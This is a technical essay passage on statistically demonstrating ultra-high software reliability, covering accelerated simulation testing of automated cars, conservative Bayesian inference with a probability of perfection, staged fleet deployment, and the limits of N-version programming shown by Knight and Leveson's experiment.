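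Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, applied the method to automated cars in simulated traffic. They trained a neural network to control when a nearby car made a dangerous move, such as cutting in, while the other cars behaved like the human drivers in large sets of driving data. In their basic experiment, each test was a 400-metre drive along a two-lane highway. The automated car crashed in 3.2 of every thousand tests with the dangerous moves added. After weighting, this agreed with the rate of 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ per test measured in ordinary simulated traffic. To estimate the rate to within 30%, ordinary simulation needed 190 million tests and the accelerated version about 91,000, or 2,100 times fewer.

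Feng and colleagues also drove a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. With ordinary traffic, they would have needed more than 20 million tests on each, so the speed-up was about 100,000 times. But for these track tests they used simplified models of human drivers, because even accelerated testing with the full models would have taken around 10,000 laps.

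If such speed-ups were also possible for much rarer failures, computing time would no longer be the main obstacle. A 100,000-fold gain would reduce 3 × 10⁹ hours to 3.4 years on one machine, and a thousand machines would need only a hundredfold gain to finish in the same time. But Feng and colleagues could check their estimate against 234 million ordinary tests because crashes were common enough to measure directly. At 60 miles per hour, the crash rate they measured is about 4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. Checking an estimate of 10⁻⁹ per hour in the same way would take nearly 40,000 times as many tests.

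The direct measurement showed that one version of the training produced an estimated crash rate that was too low. In that version, the neural network learned from traffic that it was itself controlling. If it missed a move that was likely to cause a crash, it never found that crash later, and it could even learn to avoid crashes that were hard to evaluate. Feng and colleagues corrected the error by collecting the training data with a fixed set of driving rules.

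### The traffic has to be right

Importance sampling calculates its weights from the assumed real-world frequency of each situation, so an error in that frequency causes an error in the result. If violent braking happens on ten trips in a million instead of the assumed one, the estimate in the example above is ten times too low, however many trips the tester simulates.

Feng and colleagues mainly modelled road geometry and moving vehicles, two of the six layers in a scheme that engineers use to describe driving scenarios. They suggest collecting more data on real driving to add conditions from other layers, such as weather. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), who include several members of the same team, agree in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* that a simulation has to represent both the physical surroundings and human behaviour very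 accurately.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulator that adjusts how often drivers make mistakes until the accident rate matches real statistics, a procedure that *TeraSim* (2025) describes. The simulated human drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records, and the mix of crash types is similar to that in the city of Ann Arbor. The team had no real data on traffic density, speeds or waiting times at lights to compare with the simulation.

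In this environment they tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source program for driving cars, and estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about a thousand times the human rate. An earlier version of the study, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, reports that the testing took about 3,500 laps of a simulated test town. The tests also uncovered faults that nobody had been looking for. In a small roundabout, for example, the automated car tried to steer around a vehicle that had edged into its path and then got stuck, but only when the two vehicles were in one particular relative position. The developers fixed the fault after the team reported it.

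Even if the traffic model were wrong by a factor of ten, Autoware.Universe would still be about a hundred times worse than a human driver. But an error of that size would invalidate a claim that a car only just meets a strict limit. Matching the human crash rate is also weak evidence that a simulator is accurate enough to test automated cars, because they may fail in situations that people handle easily. Such situations barely affect human accident statistics, so a simulator can match those statistics while getting the frequency of these situations badly wrong.

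### Failures outside the sampled region

Importance sampling also requires some idea of where the failures are. Suppose the automated car in the braking example also crashes on one trip in a million because low sun hides a stopped truck. The true crash probability is now 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. A tester who doesn't know about the problem leaves low sun at its natural frequency, and 1,000 simulated trips will almost certainly include no such crash. The estimate stays near 10⁻⁷, about one-eleventh of the true value.

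The method is still right on average. About one in every 2,000 batches of 1,000 trips would contain a low-sun crash at nearly full weight, and the estimate from that batch would jump to about 2 × 10⁻³. A tester who runs a single batch is very unlikely to see this jump, and the 50 braking crashes make the result look precise.

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove that this can happen in a simple mathematical case where the input follows a bell curve and the system fails if the input is far enough out in either tail. If the tester samples around only one tail, the estimate settles on the probability of that tail alone. The scatter in the results should warn the tester, but it is very likely to look acceptable. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) extends the warning to two popular methods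 that search for the failure region automatically.

Ideally, the tester would simulate only failures, in their natural proportions, and a single run would then give the exact failure probability. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) points out that constructing this scheme requires already knowing that probability. Practical algorithms approximate the scheme by learning from many examples of failures, but there may be no examples for a system whose failure probability may be close to 10⁻⁹.

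Some methods make the search for failures more efficient. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023), written with aviation in mind, fits a fast statistical model to a small number of runs of the real system and samples the model instead. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* recommends finding the likely failure region first, concentrating the tests there and then certifying the failure probability. Either approach can miss a failure region that the first runs did not reach.

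Arief and colleagues offer a stronger guarantee by training a classifier to draw a boundary that encloses every failure, so that the resulting estimate errs on the high side. The guarantee holds if, roughly, once conditions are bad enough to cause a failure, making them more extreme never makes them safe again. This assumption is plausible for a car that has too little room to brake. Software often behaves differently. Littlewood and Strigini note that its failures come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events, not from too much of some identifiable stress. The A330's computers handled most false sensor spikes but failed when several came 1.2 seconds apart, so a tester who only made the spikes larger could easily have missed the fault.

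## How much can earlier evidence and Bayesian reasoning add?

The calculations so far treat the test record as almost the only evidence about a program. But before testing begins, the people who judge a flight computer already know who built it, how simple it is, which reviews it has passed and how similar machines have behaved. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with the test results. The earlier evidence adds little if it supports only a vague hope of a low failure rate, but much more if it supports a belief that the program has no dangerous faults at all.

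### What a test does to a belief

To turn a prior into a posterior, an assessor needs the likelihood of each possible failure rate, which is the probability that a program with that rate would produce the observed test result. The assessor multiplies each rate's prior probability by its likelihood and rescales the products so that they add up to one.

Suppose an assessor thinks the elevator program on the test bench is equally likely to be the fault-free one or the one that fails once in ten million hours. The probability of 10,000 failure-free hours is 1 for the first program and 0.999 for the second, so a test with that result raises the probability that the program is fault-free from 50% to about 50.02%. If the faulty program failed once in a thousand hours instead, its probability of passing the test would be 0.00005, and the same result would raise the probability that the program is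 fault-free to 99.995%. The test nearly rules out a fault that causes frequent failures but barely changes the probability of one that causes rare failures.

Littlewood and Strigini did the same calculation for an assessor who considers every rate possible. They used a gamma prior, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, a and b, in which the density at rate L is proportional to L^(a−1)·e^(−bL). After T failure-free hours the posterior has the same form, with b + T in place of b. In effect, b is a number of failure-free hours that the assessor credits to the program in advance. The chance of surviving a further t hours is

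[(b + T) / (b + T + t)]^a.

With a = 1 and b = 0, this is the even-odds result for an observer who knows only the test record.

Littlewood and Strigini then asked what an assessor would have to believe beforehand for 1,000 hours of testing to support a median life of a million hours, meaning an even chance of surviving that long. If a is 1, b must be 999,000, so the assessor already expected a median life of 999,000 hours and the test added the last thousand. They concluded that such a short test supports such a strong claim only for someone who nearly believed it at the start.

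A prior with a = 0.1 and b = 1 also builds in a strong belief that the program is reliable, even though it puts the median life at only about 1,000 hours before the test. Before anyone has run the program, this prior gives a 26% chance that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁶ per hour and a 13% chance that it is below 10⁻⁹. That belief is why the median life rises to about a million hours after the test.

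### Believing in perfection

Evidence about design and construction rarely supports a specific failure rate. In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) see no scientific basis for claiming that a given set of precautions will bring the rate below a given threshold. The precautions are meant to prevent faults, and in a simple product they may prevent all of them.

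Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, came to the same idea by asking what certification gains from setting more objectives for more critical software. The aviation software standard DO-178C sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for the least critical of four levels. Much of the work is examining requirements and code rather than running the program. Nobody expects to find faults at that stage, and finding them would cast doubt on the whole development. They argue that the extra objectives make the assessor more confident of one fixed property, the absence of faults that could cause failures of the severity in question.

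The probability of perfection, q, is an assessor's probability that a system contains no fault that could ever cause a critical failure. Such a system may still misspell a message on a screen. But a program can follow its specification correctly and still be imperfect, because the specification may be wrong. The A330's computers applied their designers' rule for handling false sensor readings, but the rule was faulty.

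A program without such faults never fails critically, so the chance of surviving a period of any length is at least q. If q is 0.95, the elevator program has at least a 95% chance of getting through the fleet's 9 × 10⁷ hours. An observer who knew only that it had passed 10,000 hours of testing would put that chance at one in 9,000. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that q also stays the same when the operational profile changes, as long as the range of demands and the required responses stay the same, so the assessor no longer has to know how often each situation arises.

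A high q isn't enough by itself. Strigini and Povyakalo argue that 90% confidence in perfection would meet the wording of the aviation rule, which requires that no catastrophic condition be expected in the life of the aircraft type. But few people would accept a program if the other 10% included the possibility that it fails on one flight in a hundred. Testing can address that possibility, because a program that bad would soon fail in tests.

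### The worst case after a clean test

To combine q with test results, the assessor also needs to know how the remaining probability, 1 − q, is distributed over the possible failure rates of a faulty program. Nobody can justify a particular distribution, so Strigini and Povyakalo look for the one that gives the lowest chance of future survival.

In the worst case, a faulty program has only one possible failure rate. Suppose instead that it could have any of several rates. Programs with low rates are the most likely to pass the test and to keep working afterwards. Passing the test makes the low rates more probable, which raises the predicted survival. Replacing the several rates with a single rate that has the same overall chance of passing removes this effect, so the predicted survival falls or stays the same.

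Let u be the chance that a program with this single rate passes the test, and let the future be k times as long as the test. The program survives both with probability u^(1+k). By Bayes' rule, the chance of future survival after a failure-free test is

W = [q + (1 − q)·u^(1+k)] / [q + (1 − q)·u].

If u is close to zero, the test would have exposed the fault, so a program that passed is almost certainly perfect and W is close to one. If u is close to one, the fault hardly ever causes a failure and W is again close to one. The lowest value lies in between. Setting the derivative to zero gives

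u^k · [(1 + k)·q + k·(1 − q)·u] = q,

and at that point W = (1 + k)·u^k. Since the numerator of W is at least q and the denominator is at most one, W never falls below q.

For q = 0.95 and a future ten times as long as the test, u is about 0.784 and W is about 0.964. The least favourable fault has a 78% chance of passing the test and causes a failure about once in four test lengths. For the observer with no prior information, the chance of surviving the same period is 1/11, or 9%. The same calculation for other values gives:

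| Probability of perfection before the test | Future as long as the test | Ten times as long | A hundred times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prior information | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 60% | 52% |
| 0.9 | 97.4% | 92.7% | 90.5% |
| 0.95 | 98.7% | 96.4% | 95.3% |
| 0.99 | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.1% |

Each value in the last column is only slightly above q. A test improves predictions for a period about as long as the test itself, and beyond that the assessor depends almost entirely on the belief held before the test.

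### 95% confidence is not a rate of 10⁻⁹

With q = 0.95, the assessor starts with a 5% chance that the program is faulty and ends with a worst-case chance of 3.6% that it fails in the period considered. Most of the assessor's confidence therefore came from the prior. The result also doesn't establish that the failure rate meets the aviation limit. The assessor's average failure rate just after a clean test of T hours can be as high as 0.019/T. For 10,000 hours this is 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is 1,900 times the limit. Lowering it to 10⁻⁹ would require a clean test of 1.9 × 10⁷ hours, or about 2,200 years. That is far less than 342,000 years, but still too long for any manufacturer to wait.

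Over the fleet's whole life of 9 × 10⁷ hours, however, a program that fails at exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour has a 9% chance of causing at least one crash, whereas a program with a 95% chance of perfection has at most a 5% chance. But unlike the failure rate, which is a property of the program, the 95% is an assessor's opinion. If that opinion is wrong, the program could fail at any rate low enough to have passed the test.

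The argument also fails after a single failure of the program. The probability of perfection drops to zero, and since the assessor has said nothing about how likely a faulty program is to fail, the worst-case chance of future survival is zero too. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this appropriate, because when a product thought to be practically immune to design faults fails, the normal reaction is to withdraw it until someone has found the cause.

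### Choosing the least favourable prior

Conservative Bayesian inference generalises this method. The assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence can justify and computes the least favourable conclusion that any prior fitting those beliefs would give. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced it to examine an argument that seems to have come up during the licensing of Sizewell B. The argument was roughly that people were fairly confident the software's probability of failure on demand was below 10⁻⁴, so they could claim only 10⁻³ and treat that as certain.

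Let y be the strong claim and x the assessor's doubt about it. In the worst case, the probability of failure is exactly y if the claim is true and one if it is false. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

y·(1 − x) + x = x + y − xy.

For this to be 10⁻³ when y is 10⁻⁴, x must be about 0.0009, so the assessor needs 99.91% confidence in the strong claim. An assessor who is only 99% sure gains very little from a tenfold safety margin.

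Even a short test can strengthen a reliability claim, because it rules out programs that nearly always fail. An assessor who is 99% confident that the failure probability is at most 0.0005 can initially claim only 0.0105. After 50 failure-free demands, the figure falls to 0.00057. No amount of further testing can bring it below 0.0005, because the assessor's belief allows for a program with exactly that failure probability. A stronger claim requires a further belief about lower failure probabilities, and Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues expect experts to be more comfortable with a belief in perfection than with a very small probability of failure. An engineer can cite a simple, formally verified design as a reason to believe that a program is perfect, but would find it much harder to explain why a program too complex to be correct should fail only once in ten million demands.

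A pessimistic prior can still lead to an optimistic conclusion. Suppose an assessor gives a program a 50% chance of perfection and, if it is faulty, considers every failure probability from zero to one equally likely. A faulty program would then fail on half its demands on average. Almost any program that bad would fail within 1,000 demands, so after 1,000 failure-free demands the assessor would give the program a 99.9% chance of surviving another 10,000. With the same 50% chance of perfection, the worst-case prior gives only 60%. Strigini and Povyakalo warn against the flat prior for this reason, and note that the least favourable prior for one question is generally not the least favourable for another.

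Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve the problem for any number of stated beliefs and for tests with or without failures. The assessor divides the possible failure probabilities into ranges and states how likely each range is. In the worst case, all the probability in each range sits at a single point, usually one end. Strigini and Povyakalo's result is the special case in which perfection is one possibility and a single range covers everything else.

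By their calculations, an unjustified prior curve can reduce the testing needed to support a claim about tenfold. With a flat prior, 4,602 failure-free demands support a 99% chance that the next 46 will also be failure-free. If the assessor keeps only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure probability, divided at 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, the same claim takes 46,861 failure-free demands. The difference comes entirely from the shape of the curve within the ranges.

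Salako and Muhammad also show that an assessor can regain confidence after a failure only if they said in advance how likely the program is to be imperfect but still very reliable. With only two ranges, the worst-case chance of future survival stays at zero after one failure, even if millions of successes follow. With the three ranges above, one failure raises the total from 46,861 demands to 52,320.

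### When passing more tests lowers confidence

All these results assume that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao found that an assessor who doubts this can eventually lose confidence in the software as failure-free tests accumulate, because easy tests or a faulty oracle would explain even an endless run of passes.

A belief in possible perfection supplies a rival explanation that also never fades. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, work out where the competition ends. Let b be the required bound on the failure probability and φ the assessor's prior probability that the tests are positively correlated. A perfect program passes every test with probability one. A program just worse than b, with perfectly correlated tests, passes them all with probability 1 − b. After a very long failure-free test, nothing else is credible,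 and the worst-case confidence in b approaches

q / [q + (1 − b)·φ].

This holds as long as φ is no greater than 1 − q. If q is 0.7, φ is 0.05 and b is 10⁻⁴, the confidence rises to about 93% and stops there, because the program would be expected to pass further tests under either explanation. The assessor needs a different kind of evidence, such as a check that the oracle recognises failures.

If φ is as large as 1 − q, testing is useless in the worst case, because the assessor has to allow for the possibility that the tests can't catch any of the faulty programs. The confidence then stays at about q from the first test onwards. For the elevator program with q = 0.95, a 5% doubt about the tests is enough to cause this.

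Doubts about independence have a far more severe effect if the system has no chance of being perfect. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, 100,000 failure-free demands support a bound of 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ at 99% confidence if the tests are independent. If their independence is in doubt, the bound can be as high as 0.1.

Surprisingly, a few failures can help. They show that the tests can produce and record failures, which rules out perfect correlation. A long run of successes afterwards can then raise the confidence towards certainty, provided that the assessor's other beliefs were strong enough, but this takes a much longer test. When no failures occur, it makes almost no difference if the assessor suspects that failures and successes tend to alternate, for example because the tester has mixed very hard demands with easy ones.

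### Starting with a small fleet

A new aircraft type doesn't need thirty years' worth of confidence on its first day. It needs enough for the first few aircraft in their first year, and their record can then help to justify the next step. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, call this staged deployment "bootstrapping" and use the worst-case formula to calculate how fast it can safely go. They give the probability of perfection that an assessor needs beforehand, depending on how far ahead the prediction reaches and how confident it has to be:

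| Future operation, as a multiple of past operation | For a 90% chance of no accident | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Bloomfield and Rushby sketch the method for a critical system, starting with 95% confidence that the system is perfect. If the first few copies will operate for a total of 100,000 hours in their first year, then 10,000 hours of failure-free testing, a tenth of that total, is enough to predict at least a 96.4% chance of no failures that year.

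If each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year, about 33 can fly in that first year. If nothing goes wrong, the record reaches 110,000 hours and supports another 1.1 million, enough for about 370 aircraft in the second year. After a second year without failure, the record of 1.2 million hours supports another 12 million, or four years of flying for the full fleet of a thousand. The chance of a failure across all the stages is at most 5%, rather than the sum of each stage's worst-case risk, because a perfect program passes every stage.

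A record of past operation justifies confidence for a shorter period if the fleet is growing. Under steady production, total operation grows with the square of the time since production began, so a record that justifies k times as much future operation lasts for only √(k + 1) − 1 times the period that produced it. With k = 5, the first year's record covers about another year and a half, whereas it would cover five years for a fleet of constant size.

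A sudden expansion can shorten this period sharply. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini describe a pilot project in which five automated industrial vehicles run for two years without an accident. If the manufacturer then adds ten vehicles a month, the period of justified confidence drops to about ten months before it starts to grow again. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that keeps the period from falling below 15.4 months.

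A software update resets the count, as with any test record, unless the developers can show that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. Even without updates, a fleet that meets its requirement will eventually have an accident. A car type with an accident rate of exactly 10⁻⁸ per kilometre has about a 10% chance of an accident in its first ten million kilometres. Under the basic method, that accident would wipe out all confidence, because the method provides no way to tell bad luck from a bad design.

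Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini don't expect anyone to have substantial confidence that self-driving cars on public roads are perfect. They consider an assessor who is 80% confident that the accident rate is no more than 10⁻⁸ per kilometre, and they treat a rate that low as zero over a short period. If the assessor wants a 90% chance of no accident, one car's month without an accident justifies running three cars the next month. At 10,000 kilometres per car per month, the approximation holds for roughly the first hundred car-months. After that, the small assumed rate starts to matter, and the assessor needs better evidence about the cars as well as more driving.

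### Who bears the early risk

Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, rejects bootstrapping from a record of accident-free driving. *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (Koopman, 2022) argues that this approach exposes the public to undue risk, and that adding a claim of probable perfection doesn't solve the problem. He makes the same objection to phased releases of software updates. In his slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), he concludes that "safety testing" without a driver is unsafe. He suggests building up the safety case in stages instead. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for a stated use.

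Bloomfield and Rushby agree with Koopman about bootstrapping that relies on testing and experience alone, and report that he accepts the method when it starts from justified prior confidence. They also concede that early users bear more risk than later ones, who benefit from the record early users created. They reply that the estimated risk is low enough at every stage, even at the start, when it is highest. They compare this to the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", under which an operator may begin with a tolerable risk and use experience to reduce it.

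This reply works only if q is considerably higher than 95%. In the aircraft example, the average failure rate could be as high as 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ per hour at the start of the first year, 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ at the start of the second and 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ at the start of the third. The first passengers may therefore face about 120 times the risk of those who fly two years later. A ten-hour flight in the first month would have up to a 2 in 100,000 chance of a crash from this one program. If an aircraft depended on twenty such programs, each independently at its worst case, the odds of a crash in the first year would be about even. So 95% confidence in each program is too low for an aircraft with many of them.

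Consent also matters. A mining company can keep people away from its automated trucks until the trucks have built up a record, but pedestrians near a driverless car cannot choose whether to be exposed to the risk. A low average risk over the fleet's whole life does not protect the people who encounter its first cars.

### Where could q come from?

The method depends on a value for q, the probability that the program has no faults. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest estimating it from the record of similar products that the same organisation developed in the same way, or from knowledge of how well the verification steps work. For example, if programs of a certain kind reach final verification with an average of half a fault each, and verification finds 90% of faults, an average of 0.05 faults remain. At most 5% of the programs can then contain a fault, so q is at least 0.95.

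Both sources require data that few organisations have. They also depend on knowing how many faults past products contained, which a long record without failures can't show. After 20 million flight hours, the A330's flight computers might well have counted as a success, even though they contained a fault that had not yet caused a failure.

Expert judgement is a poor substitute. People estimate probabilities well when they get quick and frequent feedback, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An expert on critical software sees few products in a career and rarely learns how many of them were perfect. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini point out that confidence can be very wrong even after expensive development and checking. The first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system, for example, was certain to destroy the rocket.

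An assessor can check a claimed q against records by applying the zero-failure arithmetic to programs instead of hours. If q is 0.95, the chance that 59 independent programs are all perfect is just under 5%. So 59 perfect programs in a row from the same process would support a q of at least 0.95 at 95% confidence, and a q of at least 0.99 would take 299. This is far less demanding than 342,000 years of testing, but few manufacturers build 59 comparable flight-control programs, and fewer still do so without changing their methods.

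Strigini and Povyakalo propose that, instead of requiring past programs to be known to be perfect, the assessor require only a failure rate so low that it hardly matters over the period of interest. For a small fleet over a few years, that rate need not be extremely low. But for the full fleet over its whole life, the past products would need records long enough to support rates of 10⁻⁹ or lower, which brings back the original problem.

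Rushby and colleagues proposed an experiment to find out what q people assign and whether it is realistic. They would ask certifiers about groups of objectives in DO-178C, such as how many of 100 systems that had met all seven objectives in one section might ever fail because of a flaw in their detailed requirements. They would also count how many such systems had been in service without a failure of that kind. They would then combine the answers into a value of q for the whole standard, model how confidence grows with the fleet, and ask certifiers whether the resulting argument was plausible. The researchers acknowledged that certifiers may be overconfident and that a service record may be too short to reveal the remaining faults.

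Bloomfield and Rushby still assume, rather than measure, the 95% in their more recent calculation. Salako and Muhammad write that conservative Bayesian inference for ultra-high reliability needs prior beliefs that strongly influence the conclusion, and that it would be useful to identify when such beliefs can be justified.

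## Can several independently written versions multiply their reliability?

An assessor who can't justify strong confidence in one program might ask for several. In N-version programming, which Chen and Avizienis proposed in 1978, separate teams write the same program from the same specification. All the versions receive the same inputs, and a voter outputs the majority answer, so the output is still correct if two of three versions are correct. If the versions failed independently, a few weeks of testing could support a claim of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. In experiments they have not failed independently, and measuring how often they fail together takes as long as testing a single program.

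### What independence would buy

The idea comes from hardware, where engineers often build a system from several channels, subsystems that can each perform the same safety function. Butler and Finelli consider it reasonable to assume that the channels' parts break independently if the channels have separate boxes and power supplies. N-version programming applies the same idea to design mistakes.

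With three versions, the voted system fails only if at least two versions fail on the same input. If each fails with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of this is

3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3p².

Each of the three pairs has a joint failure probability of p², and the second term corrects for counting the triple failure three times. If p is 10⁻⁶ per input, the system fails with probability 3 × 10⁻¹².

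The elevator program runs 36,000 cycles an hour. Three voted versions could together stay below 10⁻⁹ failures per hour even if each failed once in 290 hours. A failure-free test of about 870 hours, or five weeks, would show with 95% confidence that a version is that reliable. Testing a single program to the 10⁻⁹ target would take 342,000 years. Avizienis suggested that combining versions that had not been through the usual testing might reduce costs while increasing reliability.

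Unless the versions fail independently, the calculation barely narrows down the system's probability of failure. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that run once a second, each with a 10⁻⁶ probability of failing on each run. The system's probability of failing in an hour is about 10⁻⁸ if the versions fail independently, but could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻² if they don't.

### Joint failures are as hard to measure as single ones

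Butler and Finelli adapt an argument from Miller to show why testing can't fill this gap. Whenever two of the three versions fail together, the system fails, so the system can't be more reliable than any pair. For two versions A and B,

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + [P(both fail) − P(A fails) × P(B fails)].

Testers can estimate the first term, because each version fails often enough to measure. The term in brackets is the excess caused by shared weaknesses. It is zero if the versions fail independently, but otherwise it need not be small. Showing, by testing the pair directly, that both versions fail together less than once in a billion hours still takes 3 × 10⁹ hours.

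In one of their examples, each of three versions has a 10⁻⁵ chance of failing in any hour. If the versions were independent, any given pair would both fail in the same hour with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, or 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the three pairs together. If coincident failures actually occurred at 10⁻⁷ per hour, each version would fail about nine times in 100 years of testing, but there would be a 92% chance of seeing no coincident failure. The testers might well conclude that the versions are independent and claim a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is more than 300 times too low.

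Butler and Finelli concede that someone might find a formula that predicts joint failures from quantities that are easier to measure. But they see little hope of deriving one from fundamental laws, because programming errors arise in human minds. An experiment could check such a formula only on versions that fail together often enough to observe. Experiments can therefore refute independence but can't establish it for ultra-reliable software.

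### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program reads a set of radar points and decides whether to launch an interceptor by checking 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests.

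Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six versions never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.0007 per input. Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if the versions had failed independently. On two inputs, eight versions failed together. The observed count was about 100 standard deviations above the prediction, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

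Some programmers made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. All the common faults in the preliminary analysis involved versions from both universities, so shared teaching doesn't explain the overlap.

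Avizienis and several of his former students objected that the experiment used small programs written by students, through a casual process with too little testing, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson replied that their versions failed less often than those in the critics' experiments, wherever the critics had published failure rates. The critics had also counted identical faults without testing statistically whether failures coincided. A NASA-led study of 20 programs, developed by a method close to the critics' own, did test this and also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently.

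Knight and Leveson have the stronger case in this exchange, partly because their claim was narrow. They concluded only that independence did not hold for the program they studied, and said the result might not extend to others.

Joseph, one of the former students, objected that a voted system gives a wrong answer only if a majority of versions make similar errors. If they fail in different ways, the voter can detect the disagreement. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that produces no output has also failed. That is true of the elevator program, which can't stop in mid-flight. Joseph's objection has more force where stopping is usually safe, as on a railway. One Swedish railway used two programs and turned the signals red whenever the programs disagreed. Even there, comparing the programs can't catch a mistake they share.

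The same limitation affects testing. Knight and Leveson describe a common proposal to run two versions on large numbers of inputs and assume that the output is correct whenever they agree. This makes outputs easy to check, but it misses cases where both versions give the same wrong output, which are also the failures that voting cannot catch.

### Some inputs are harder for everyone

Many of the coincident failures came from faults that looked unrelated and sometimes lay in different parts of the programs. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had already proposed a model that can explain this. In this model, some inputs are more difficult than others, and teams that never communicate still tend to fail on the difficult ones.

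Let θ(x) be the probability that a version from a randomly chosen team fails on input x. If two teams work separately, both versions fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over the operational profile, this gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance, which measures how much the difficulty varies. The first term is the prediction under independence. The second is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult, so separate development alone doesn't make failures independent.

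Suppose one input in 1,000 is hard and each version has a 10% chance of failing on it, while no version ever fails on the rest:

| Event | On a hard input | Over all inputs | Over all inputs, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version fails | 0.1 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Two given versions both fail | 0.01 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁸ |
| At least two of three fail | 0.028 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |

Consider an example in which one input in 1,000 is hard, and each version has a 10% chance of failing on a hard input but never fails on the others. Each version then fails on one input in 10,000 overall. When one version fails, the input must be hard, so a second version has a 10% chance of failing too. Two versions therefore fail together a thousand times more often than they would if their failures were independent. Majority voting among three versions reduces the failure probability by a factor of 3.6, instead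 of about 3,300.

Littlewood and Miller extended the model to teams that use different methods, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. If θ_A and θ_B are the difficulties of an input under methods A and B, then

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard under both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard under one tend to be easy under the other. In the example, suppose half of the hard inputs can cause failures only under method A and the other half only under method B, and that each hard input has a 20% chance of causing a failure under the method it affects. Each version still fails on one input in 10,000, but the two never fail together, which is better than if they failed independently. Diversity can therefore work very well in principle, if developers can find methods with different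 weaknesses.

For ultra-high reliability, the difficulty is measuring the covariance. Suppose one cycle in a trillion is so hard that each version of the elevator program has a 50% chance of failing on it. Three versions with majority voting would then fail at a rate of 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, 18 times the limit. A tester would have to run one version for about 3,000 years to expect one such cycle.

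Debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off.

### The gains are real

Voting usually helps, even when the versions don't fail independently. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the average failure rate fell from 0.0007 for one version to 0.00004 for three voted versions, about a 17-fold improvement. In the NASA study, the rate fell from 0.006 to 0.0002, a 30-fold improvement. If failures had been independent, Knight and Leveson's voted systems would have had an average failure rate of about one in a million, some 40 times lower than the actual rate. A 17-fold gain is still well worth having, although the same money might achieve more if spent on better testing or formal verification. Knight and Leveson knew of only one experiment that had compared N-version programming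 with alternatives.

Airbus has used separately written programs since the A310, where two of them control the wing flaps and slats. If their outputs differ by more than a set amount, the system disconnects and the crew follows backup procedures. Airbus later used separately written programs in the main flight controls of the A320 and its successors, including the A330 and A340. Those two types had only one upset like that of October 2008 in more than 28 million flight hours.

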